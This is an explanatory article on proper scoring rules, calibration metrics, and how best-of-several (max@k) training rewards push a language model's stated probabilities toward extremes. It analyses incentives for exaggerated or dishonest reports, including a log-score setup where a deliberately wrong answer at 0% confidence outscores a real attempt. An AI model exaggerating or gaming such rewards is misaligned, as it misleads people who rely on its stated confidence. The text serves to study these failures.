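# How rewarding the best of several samples pushes reported probabilities toward 0 and 1

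## Scoring rules, calibration and training on several samples

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasts, statisticians use them to fit models, and developers of language models have begun to use them as rewards in training. Suppose that 70% of the events a language model can't distinguish from a given event happen. The model could report a probability of 70% or 99% for that event, and the scoring rule determines which report earns the higher score on average.

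Under the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, 70% does. Let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score, used as a reward, is minus the squared gap between report and outcome. A report of 0.70 earns −0.09 when the event happens and −0.49 when it does not, so over many such events it averages

$$0.7 \times (-0.09) + 0.3 \times (-0.49) = -0.21.$$

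If the belief is 0.70, a report of 0.99 gets a Brier reward of either −0.0001 or −0.9801, and averages about −0.294. A report of 0.70 averages −0.21, which is higher by 0.0841, the square of 0.99 − 0.70. For any belief $p$ and report $q$, the average reward is $-p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$. The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief.

The 99% report scores higher on seven occasions out of ten, but its average score is lower because it does so badly on the other three. A training method that ignores the bad occasions whenever a good one is available might well favour 99%.

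### What makes a scoring rule proper

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected log score of −0.61, while reporting 99% gives −1.39. The log score has no lower bound, and a forecaster who reports 100% for an event that doesn't happen scores minus infinity.

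Some plausible scoring rules don't give honest reports the best average score. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives the absolute difference between report and outcome as an example. If the score is the negative of this difference and the belief is 0.70, an honest report averages −0.42, a report of 0.99 averages −0.304 and a report of 1 averages −0.30, so the best strategy is to round the belief up to 1.

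All the smooth proper rules for a yes-or-no event share one structure, and it makes later derivations much shorter. Write $S(q,1)$ for the score of report $q$ if the event happens and $S(q,0)$ for its score if not. For the honest report to be best at every belief $p$, the expected score must be flat there: $p\,S'(p,1) + (1-p)\,S'(p,0) = 0$, where the dash marks the rate of change in the report. Rearranged, this makes $S'(p,1)/(1-p)$ equal to $-S'(p,0)/p$. Call that common value $w(p)$, and the two rates become

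$$S'(q,1) = (1-q)\,w(q), \qquad S'(q,0) = -\,q\,w(q).$$

Raise the report slightly, and the score rises at rate $(1-q)w(q)$ if the event happens and falls at rate $q\,w(q)$ if it does not. A forecaster with belief $p$ expects a net rate of

$$p(1-q)\,w(q) - (1-p)\,q\,w(q) = (p-q)\,w(q).$$

When $w$ is positive, moving a report towards $p$ from either side increases the expected score, so the expected score is highest at $q = p$, whatever the shape of $w$. Buja and colleagues prove the result for losses, where the signs are reversed, and trace it to work from the 1960s. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general version, due to Mark Schervish, that also covers scoring rules with jumps.

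Proper scoring rules differ in their weight $w(q)$. For the Brier score it is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at a report of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists the same two weights and explains them through decisions. Someone who acts only when the probability exceeds a threshold $c$ loses something when a bad forecast falls on the wrong side of $c$, and $w(c)$ sets how much that loss counts. The log score therefore gives far more weight than the Brier score to decisions with thresholds close to 0 or 1.

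By the same formula, reporting $q$ when the belief is $p$ worsens the expected score by the integral of $(t-p)\,w(t)$ from $p$ to $q$, or roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}w(p)(q-p)^2$ when $q$ is close to $p$. Under the Brier score, reporting 75% with a belief of 70% worsens it by only 0.0025. Properness guarantees that the honest report is optimal, but nearby reports score almost as well, so a modest extra incentive from elsewhere in the training objective will shift the report.

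### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). With the reports sorted into bins by probability, ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean report and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of reports in the bin. Suppose a model reports 90% on 60 answers and gets 45 right, and reports 60% on another 40 and gets 24 right. The first bin has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

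Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on how one draws the bins, and that a model can push it toward zero by always reporting its average success rate. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested language models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Answering "28.5%" every time would have given an ECE of zero on that set and an average squared error of 0.204. The untrained language model had an ECE of 0.110 and a squared error of 0.186. It was worse calibrated but still forecast better, because it could partly tell likely events from unlikely ones.

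ECE also ignores direction, since it treats reports that are too high and reports that are too low alike. An extreme report is not necessarily overconfident, because a model that says 99% about things that happen 99% of the time is well informed. A report is exaggerated when it is closer to 0 or 1 than the model's belief, so detecting exaggeration requires the sign of the gap as well as its size.

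### Training a language model on a score

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding what it produces. For one prompt, the training program samples several responses, which together form a rollout group, and gives each a reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. The adjustment rests on an identity that Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, state as their starting point:

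$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability of producing response $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $x$ more likely. The left side is the change that would raise the expected reward fastest, which can't be computed directly. The right side is an average over samples, so the basic policy gradient method estimates it from sampled responses and moves the parameters to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

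Most programs first subtract the group's mean reward, so that above-average responses gain probability and below-average ones lose it. The difference between a response's reward and the mean is called its advantage. Subtracting the mean reduces noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in this way. The model read what was available about an event before a cutoff date, reasoned, and reported a probability. It did so eight times per question, and all eight reports faced the same outcome. This is the shared-outcome case. A smaller made-up group shows what the updates do. Four responses report 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 under the Brier reward:

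| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

On any single question, the highest reported probability scores best if the event happened and the lowest scores best if it did not, so an honest report between them never scores best. Training reinforces the honest report most strongly only on average over many questions, and only if every response, including the bad ones, keeps its full reward.

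Under that condition, the method works reasonably well. Training on the log score cut the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, and training on the Brier score cut it to 0.057. Squared error fell to about 0.165 in both cases. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so it is weak evidence for ranking one rule above the other, but both trained models clearly beat the untrained one. Turtel and colleagues built on a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), but deliberately left out its division by the group's standard deviation, a step that can distort the incentive by itself.

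In the other common set-up, own-answer confidence, the model gives an answer together with the chance that this answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. An answer with chance $p$ of being right, honestly reported, gets $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%, even though that report is perfectly calibrated. If the log score replaces the squared gap, a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher reward than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is surely wrong, with a confidence of 0%, gets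 0.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues found an ECE of 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training on the combined reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

### Rewarding the best of several samples

All of the training so far scores each response separately. Three related ideas score the group by its best member.

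Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample has a 30% chance, pass@4 is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. Extra samples raise the chance of success by the largest factor on problems that the model rarely solves. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that pass@k is then close to $k$ times the single-sample chance. For example, if each sample has a 1% chance, pass@8 is about 7.7%.

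Max@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples, extends pass@k to rewards other than 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes code that passes 20% of the tests half the time and 80% the other half, and the reward is the fraction passed. The average reward is 0.5. At least one of two samples passes 80% with probability 0.75, so max@2 is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. When every reward is 0 or 1, max@k reduces to pass@k (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025, *The Best of N Worlds*).

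These measures describe best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ samples, scores them and keeps the top one. If three programs pass 4, 7 and 9 of ten tests, the third is kept. This is sensible for code because one can run the tests before choosing. Nobody can score a forecast before the event, so selection among forecasts happens afterwards, in training or in judging a contest. Of three forecasts, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the highest scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it does not, so the 0.70 forecast is never selected, even if the forecaster believes 70%.

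### Three things that people call a model's probability

A model asked 100 times for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" 80 times and "Canberra" 20 times, each time adding that it is 95% sure. Its stated probability is then 95%, the chance of sampling its most common answer is 80%, and the chance that a sampled answer is right is 20%. Writers on calibration use "confidence" for the first two quantities and sometimes, loosely, for the third.

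The model samples the stated number like any other text, so it can vary from one response to the next. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to average out this variation by weighting the midpoint of each digit's range by the model's probability of writing that digit first after "0.". If the model has a 60% chance of writing a 7 and a 40% chance of writing a 9, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83.

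*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of sampling a given answer by sampling many responses, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. A model is calibrated in this sense if its largest group is right on 70% of the questions where that group has a 70% share. Reading the probability of the answer's words from a single response takes less computation but can be badly misleading. Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.36 for this method on HotpotQA, because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer gives it a high probability by the time it writes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree over whether stated numbers or word probabilities are better calibrated, and that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the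 answers stay the same.

Pass@k depends only on the chance that a sampled answer is right, so training on it doesn't favor reporting any particular probability unless the reward also depends on the reported probability.

### The question in dispute

Training on the best of several samples may push reported probabilities toward 0 and 1, which might explain why language models are often badly calibrated after reinforcement learning. One argument for this is that an objective that counts only the top score favours a spread of scores over their average, as a convex utility does, and exaggerating probabilities increases the spread. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate how such objectives favour risk with a toy problem. A policy draws numbers around a trainable mean, and the reward rises as the number approaches 1 but is zero beyond it. As the number of samples $k$ grows, the best mean moves closer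 to 1, because one sample just below 1 makes up for several above it. The toy problem contains no probability reports, so extending the result to forecasting requires a separate derivation.

There is also an argument that pass@k training reduces overconfidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates a model on few answers, while rewarding the best of $k$ samples makes variety useful again. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with ordinary reinforcement learning and saw the entropy of its output, a measure of how varied the samples are, shift toward zero. On programming-contest problems, its single-sample success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. That fall is small and does not occur in every experiment. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on mathematics rose from 62.7%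 to 69.4% under ordinary GRPO.

Calibration loss may also have little to do with best-sample objectives. Damani and colleagues blame the right-or-wrong reward, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer and so gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that maximizing expected accuracy, with nothing to preserve variety, drives all the probability onto a single response. Taken literally, this is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses would score equally well, but nothing in the objective prevents the collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that instruction tuning and training on human preferences also damage calibration, and neither needs a best-of-$k$ reward to do so.

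These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different probabilities. Rewarding the best of several samples could push a model's stated probabilities toward 0 and 1 when the reward depends on them, while also making its sampled answers more varied.

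## Why a convex value for scores makes exaggeration pay

The argument that rewarding the best sample encourages exaggeration starts from an older result about people, that a proper scoring rule keeps forecasters honest only if they care about their average score and not about how widely it varies. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example. An analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success, and an investor pays her according to the Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 whatever happens. If she dislikes risk enough, she will report 50%.

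The same payments can also tempt an analyst to exaggerate. A report of 100% pays 100 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it also averages 75. The two dishonest reports are equally far from the analyst's belief and lower the average payment by the same amount, but the report of 100% carries the most risk possible and the other carries none. An analyst who likes gambles enough will report 100%.

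### The best report when scores have a curved value

Let a forecaster with belief $p$ value a score $s$ at $u(s)$, where $u$ rises with the score. The forecaster picks the report $q$ that maximizes

$$p\,u(S(q,1)) + (1-p)\,u(S(q,0)).$$

At the best report, a slight change in $q$ must gain nothing. Under a proper rule the score rises at rate $(1-q)w(q)$ if the event happens and falls at rate $q\,w(q)$ if it does not. Each of these now counts in proportion to $u'$, the value of one more point at the score in question, so the two sides balance when

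$$p\,(1-q)\,w(q)\,u'(S(q,1)) = (1-p)\,q\,w(q)\,u'(S(q,0)).$$

The weight $w(q)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{u'(S(q,1))}{u'(S(q,0))}.$$

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive this condition for every smooth proper rule. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, gives the version for any number of outcomes, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by $u'$ at the score that outcome would bring, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

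If $u$ is a straight line, the last fraction is 1 and the best report equals the belief. If $u$ is convex, an extra point is worth more when the score is already high. Under both the Brier and the log score, a report above one half scores better when the event happens than when it does not, so the fraction exceeds 1 and the best report has higher odds than the belief. Below one half, the fraction is less than 1 and the best report has lower odds than the belief, so in both cases the report moves away from one half. A concave $u$ makes an extra point worth less when the score is high, which has the opposite effect and moves the report toward one half.

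Any convexity, however slight, makes some exaggeration worthwhile. Exaggerating a belief slightly barely lowers the average score, but it widens the gap between the good score and the bad one in proportion to the exaggeration. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.50.

The formula finds reports at which the value is flat, but a flat point can be the worst report nearby instead of the best. This happens only when $u$ curves upward strongly enough. Bickel states an inequality that a risk-seeking forecaster must satisfy for the formula to give a maximum, but does not pursue that case. The examples below show what happens when the inequality fails.

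### Two worked cases

Exponential utility, $u(s) = e^{\lambda s}$, keeps the algebra short. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the convexity. Negative values describe risk aversion, with a minus sign in front of the exponential so that $u$ still rises. The ratio of the two slopes is now $e^{\lambda[S(q,1)-S(q,0)]}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \operatorname{logit} p + \lambda\,[S(q,1) - S(q,0)].$$

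The shift in log-odds is $\lambda$ times the gap between the two possible scores.

Under the Brier score that gap is $q^2 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - 1$, so

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \operatorname{logit} p + \lambda(2q-1).$$

The report appears on both sides of the equation because a more extreme report widens the gap, which justifies a still more extreme one. For a belief of 0.7, the report settles at about 0.81 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.93 when $\lambda = 2$.

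When $\lambda$ is above 2, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of exactly one half does better by reporting a higher or lower probability. A report of one half still satisfies the equation, but it now does worse than any nearby report. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the best report for this forecaster is about 0.855 or, equally, 0.145. The forecaster never reports anything between 0.15 and 0.85, so readers can't tell from its forecasts that it is unsure.

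Under the log score the gap is $\ln q - \ln(1-q)$, which is $\operatorname{logit} q$ itself. The equation becomes $(1-\lambda)\operatorname{logit} q = \operatorname{logit} p$, or

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-\lambda)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the power is 2. A belief of 0.7 has odds of 2.33, which square to 5.44, so the best report is about 0.84. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the power is 5 and the best report for the same belief is about 0.99. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the report approaches 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the forecaster values a log score at its exponential, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This value equals the absolute-difference score plus a constant, and the best report is 1 for any belief above one half. Bickel's inequality gives the same threshold of $\lambda = 1$.

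Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, found the opposite formula for a risk-averse forecaster, who raises the odds to a power below 1. The table compares the two cases for a belief of 0.7.

| $\lambda$ | Best report, Brier score | Best report, log score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
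| 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1 |

Risk seeking shifts the report more than risk aversion of the same strength. Moving the report toward one half shrinks the gap between the two possible scores, which weakens the reason to move further, so under any finite risk aversion the report still leans the same way as the belief. Moving away from one half widens the gap and strengthens that reason. Under the log score, $\lambda = -0.5$ shifts the report by 0.06 toward one half, and $\lambda = 0.5$ shifts it by 0.14 away from one half.

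The log score looks more fragile than the Brier score here, although Bickel concluded that it suffers least from exponential utility in most situations. Much of the difference comes from scale. Bickel rescales the rules so that they agree on the score of an uninformative report and the score of a certain, correct one. Matching the log score in this way means multiplying the Brier score by about 2.77, so $\lambda = 0.5$ for the log score corresponds to about 1.39 for the Brier score. For a belief of 0.7, the best report is then 0.84 under the log score and 0.87 under the Brier score, so the log score distorts the report slightly less. But Bickel studied only risk aversion, and the ranking reverses when the utility is strongly convex. At $\lambda = 1$ the best report under the log score is 1, because the gap between its two possible scores has no upper limit, while the matching Brier report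 is 0.97.

No smooth, strictly proper rule removes the problem completely. As the report rises, the gap between the two scores grows at rate $(1-q)w(q) + q\,w(q) = w(q)$, and the weight of such a rule can't be zero over any range of reports. Liu and Saona prove a stronger result for concave $u$. Apart from rules that ignore the report, the only rules that keep every risk-averse forecaster honest give one fixed score if the outcome called more likely occurs and a lower fixed score if it does not. (The result allows some extra freedom for reports of exactly 0 or 1.) Such a rule reveals which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, but not the probability. A designer who knows $u$ can restore honesty more easily by applying the inverse of $u$ to the scores.

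With more than two outcomes, the log-score formula raises every probability to the power $1/(1-\lambda)$ and rescales, just as lowering the sampling temperature does to a language model's next-word probabilities. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a risk-averse example with beliefs of 30%, 5% and 65%, where the best report is about 35%, 14% and 51%. The first probability rises past one third because risk aversion brings the ratio between any two probabilities closer to 1, which doesn't always bring each probability closer to one third. Convexity moves those ratios further from 1, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the same beliefs become about 17%, 0.5% and 82%.

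### Where the convexity comes from when only the best score counts

When an objective counts only the best of several scores, its value is a convex function of each score. This follows from taking the maximum and doesn't require the training program to have any attitude to risk.

Take one sample with score $s$ and let $M$ be the best score among its rivals. The group's best score is

$$\max(s, M) = M + \max(s - M, 0).$$

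The sample has no influence on $M$, so it can contribute only the second term, which is its excess over the best rival, or zero if it loses. If $M$ is −0.20, a sample that scores −0.30 or −0.90 adds nothing, and one that scores −0.05 adds 0.15.

The sample does not know $M$ in advance, so what matters is the expected excess, $u(s) = \mathbb{E}[\max(s-M,0)]$. Suppose the score improves by a tiny amount. The group's best improves by the same amount if this sample is the winner, and otherwise not at all. The slope of $u$ is therefore the chance of winning:

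$$u'(s) = \Pr(M < s).$$

A higher score can't have a lower chance of winning, so the slope never falls as $s$ rises, and $u$ is convex. This holds for any distribution of rival scores. Putting the slope into the best-report formula gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\Pr(M < S(q,1))}{\Pr(M < S(q,0))}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the odds of the event given that the sample has beaten the other samples. A forecaster whose report counts only when it wins should therefore state the probability it would hold after learning that it had won. If the report is above one half, winning is evidence for the event, because such a report scores well when the event happens.

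How far the report moves depends on the competition. Suppose that there is one rival, whose Brier score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 0. The chance of winning with score $s$ is then $1+s$, and the formula simplifies to

$$q = 3p - 1$$

for beliefs between one third and two thirds. A belief of 0.55 becomes a report of 0.65, and 0.60 becomes 0.80. From two thirds upward, the best report is 1. The case of 0.60 is easy to check. A report of 0.80 wins with probability 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so the chance of the event given a win is $0.576/(0.576+0.144)$, which is 0.80.

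With a second rival of the same kind, the best report is 0 or 1 for every belief. Even with a belief of one half, an honest report has an expected excess of 0.141, while a report of 1 has 0.167. The exponential examples explain why one more rival matters so much. The equivalent of $\lambda$ here is the rate at which the slope of $u$ grows, divided by the slope itself. When the belief is one half, favoring one side starts to do better than an honest report once this rate passes 2. At −0.25, the score of a report of one half, the rate is 1.33 with one rival and 2.67 with two.

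Weak rivals have the opposite effect. If $M$ is almost always below both of the sample's possible scores, its chance of winning is close to 1 for either outcome, and honesty is nearly optimal again.

This argument assumes that $M$ does not depend on the outcome being forecast, which is reasonable if the rivals forecast unrelated events. The assumption fails when the rivals forecast the same event, because the outcome then affects their scores as well as the sample's. The chance of winning with a given score then depends on the outcome, so no single function $u$ describes the value of a score, and winning may be evidence for either outcome.

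Economists know a simpler form of this complication as a stake in the event. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler pointed out that an expert's reports can reflect what the expert stands to gain or lose from the event as well as the payment for the forecast. If $M$ is lower by a fixed amount when the event happens, the sample is affected as if it received a bonus in that case. Armantier and Treich work out the effect of such a bonus under the quadratic rule. With no bonus, the two possible payments are equal at a report of one half, and curvature moves reports toward or away from that point. A bonus of half the maximum payment moves the point to one quarter. A forecaster with convex utility and a belief of 0.40 would then raise its report toward one half, whereas without the bonus it would lower its report.

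### Evidence from people who dislike risk

Most research on utility and scoring rules studies concave utility, since people who are paid for forecasts usually dislike risk. Robert Winkler and the meteorologist Allan Murphy studied both directions in 1970, for the quadratic score with quadratic and exponential utility. As Bickel recounts, they found that forecasters who like risk report probabilities closer to 0 or 1, while those who dislike it hedge toward equal probabilities. In a footnote, Armantier and Treich extend the result for convex utility to all proper rules whose two payments are equal at one half. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that risk-averse reports lie between one half and the belief, and that they move closer to one half as risk aversion grows. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, goes beyond expected utility to a much wider class of preferences, but that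 class covers only people who prefer mixtures of payments to extremes, so it excludes those who like risk.

Murphy and Winkler calculated in 1971 that a forecaster with quadratic utility and a belief of 0.90 should report about 0.64. Bickel's calculations with exponential utility give smaller shifts. Their size depends on how the payment at stake compares with the forecaster's risk tolerance, $1/|\lambda|$, which is roughly the sum of money at which the curvature starts to matter. When the difference in payment between an uninformative forecast and a perfect one equals the risk tolerance, the largest shift in any report is about 0.20. When the risk tolerance is ten times that difference, the largest shift is below 0.04. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 could receive up to $1,400 per unit of log score on a yes-or-no question and still report within 0.03 of their belief.

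Bickel's shifts are small because the payments are small relative to the forecaster's wealth, and a designer can make the shifts smaller by paying less. Scaling down the scores has no such effect under best-of-several selection, because the rivals' scores take the place of the risk tolerance and are on the same scale as the sample's own score. Dividing every score in a group by ten also divides $M$ by ten, so the chances of winning and the best report stay the same.

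Experiments on people confirm the direction of the concave effect, though not its exact size. In June 2009 Armantier and Treich recruited 301 people, most of them university students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants chose one of 149 pairs of payments, generated by a quadratic rule, for each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice. The events had true chances from 3% to 90%, and the top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. On average, reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with the crossing point near one half, as risk aversion predicts.

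Another group faced payments ten times as large, with a maximum slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary. Their reports moved even further toward one half. This is expected under exponential utility, because multiplying the payments by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. In a group that knew its payments were hypothetical, reports were closer to the true chances on average but noisier, with more errors in ranking the events.

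Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation. The bias was larger when participants had to work out the chance of a sum of two dice than when the dice gave the digits of a number. Expected utility predicts no difference, because the true chances were identical. In *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) found that their 93 participants reported exactly one half about 15% of the time, when honest reports would have done so 5% of the time. A smooth concave $u$ moves reports toward one half but doesn't make them cluster exactly there.

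Offerman and colleagues used such reports to build a correction. They asked each participant about events with known chances to measure how that person's reports departed from the truth, then inverted the relationship to recover the person's beliefs about events with unknown chances, such as the performance of stocks. If the correction worked perfectly, a person's corrected probabilities for mutually exclusive events would add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The correction reduced violations of this requirement but did not eliminate them.

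These results support the general mechanism, in which curvature in the value of a score shifts reports in a predictable direction. They are weaker evidence of how large the shift is when the value is convex, because the pull then grows as the report moves, and no participant in these experiments faced a convex value. The experiment in Ouagadougou also tested the effect of having a stake in the event, by giving some participants a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if it happened. These participants reported lower probabilities for likely events than the control group did, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. The shift was in the direction the theory predicted, but smaller.

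## What max@k training rewards when the reward is a probability score

When all the samples in a rollout group forecast the same event, finding the best report requires a separate calculation because the convex-utility formula does not cover that case. The calculation starts from how max@k training divides the credit for the group's best score.

### How max@k training assigns credit

The simplest method gives every sample in a group the group's highest reward. A bad response therefore gains probability when it happens to share a group with a good one, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. This effect averages out over many groups, but it makes each update noisy.

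Walder and Karkhanis credit each sample only with what it adds. The training program draws $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and considers every subset of size $k$. For each subset that contains sample $i$, it asks how far the highest reward would fall if sample $i$ were missing. With $g_j$ for the reward of sample $j$, the credit is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{I \ni i,\; |I|=k} \Big( \max_{j \in I} g_j - \max_{j \in I,\, j \neq i} g_j \Big).$$

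Their language-model experiments draw 16 samples per prompt, which contain 12,870 subsets of size $k = 8$. After the program sorts the rewards from lowest to highest, the $i$-th reward is the maximum of exactly $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ subsets, so the program can compute every sample's credit with a few weighted sums instead of listing the subsets. The method accepts any graded reward, such as the percentage of unit tests that the generated code passed, which their coding runs used.

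A developer can use a probability score as the reward in max@k training. Suppose four samples report probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the same event, and the reward is $1-(q-y)^2$, which is the Brier score plus one. In each cell below, the first number applies if the event happens and the second if it does not. The last column uses a newer estimator, described after the table.

| Report | Reward | Credit, $k=4$ | Credit, $k=2$ | Centered credit, $k=3$ |
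|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 / 0.96 | 0 / 0.12 | 0 / 0.202 | −0.05 / +0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0 / 0 | 0.047 / 0.142 | −0.05 / −0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0 / 0 | 0.113 / 0.075 | −0.05 / −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0 | 0.188 / 0 | +0.15 / −0.04 |

With $k = n = 4$ there is only one subset, so only the best sample gets credit. If the event happens, the report of 0.9 beats the next best by 0.99 − 0.84 = 0.15. If it does not, the report of 0.2 beats the next best by 0.12. The two middle reports never get credit. If the true chance is one half, they have the highest average rewards of the four, but training still makes them rarer because making the winning reports more likely leaves less probability for the others.

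With $k = 2$, the middle reports get some credit because each is the better member of some pairs, but the extreme reports get at least as much. At a true chance of one half, the reports of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 each get an average credit of 0.094, and the report of 0.2 gets 0.101. The report of 0.9 is reinforced as much as the report of 0.4, even though its average reward is clearly the lowest of the four.

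*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average of this credit is, up to a constant factor, a sample's expected excess over the best of $k-1$ other samples. This is the same quantity that made the value of a score convex when the other samples forecast unrelated events.

These credits are never negative, which adds avoidable noise to the updates. Ordinary training solves this by subtracting the group's mean reward. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) explain that subtracting the other samples' average credit would bias the update here, because each of those credits depends on how that sample's reward compares with sample $i$'s. The paper instead uses the difference between the mean best reward over groups of $k$ that include sample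 $i$ and the mean over groups of $k$ that exclude it. These differences sum to zero in every batch, and the expected update stays correct.

The last column of the table applies this to the four forecasts. The winning report gets the same credit as in the $k = 4$ column, and every other report now gets an explicit penalty. The reports of 0.4 and 0.6 are penalized whether or not the event happens.

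When Takashiro and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with their new estimator, a proxy for gradient variance was 77.4% lower at the end of training than with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator. The new estimator needs at least one sample outside each subset, so it does not cover $k = n$. Both estimators have the same objective and expected update, so the newer one reduces noise without changing which reports are best.

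### When every sample forecasts the same event

Suppose the belief is 0.70, the reward is the Brier score, and every other sample in the group reports 0.70. One more report of 0.70 adds nothing to the group's best score. A report of 1 improves it by 0.09 if the event happens, for an average gain of 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. A report of 0 improves it by 0.49 if the event does not happen, for an average gain of 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147. A report of 0 therefore has the largest average gain, even though it contradicts the belief, because the other samples already score well if the event happens.

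If every sample switched to 0, the group would do badly, so the best policy has to be a mixture of reports. No published paper appears to derive this mixture for probability reports, so the full derivation follows. It assumes that the $k$ reports are independent draws from one distribution, that the model can adopt any distribution, and that training finds the best one.

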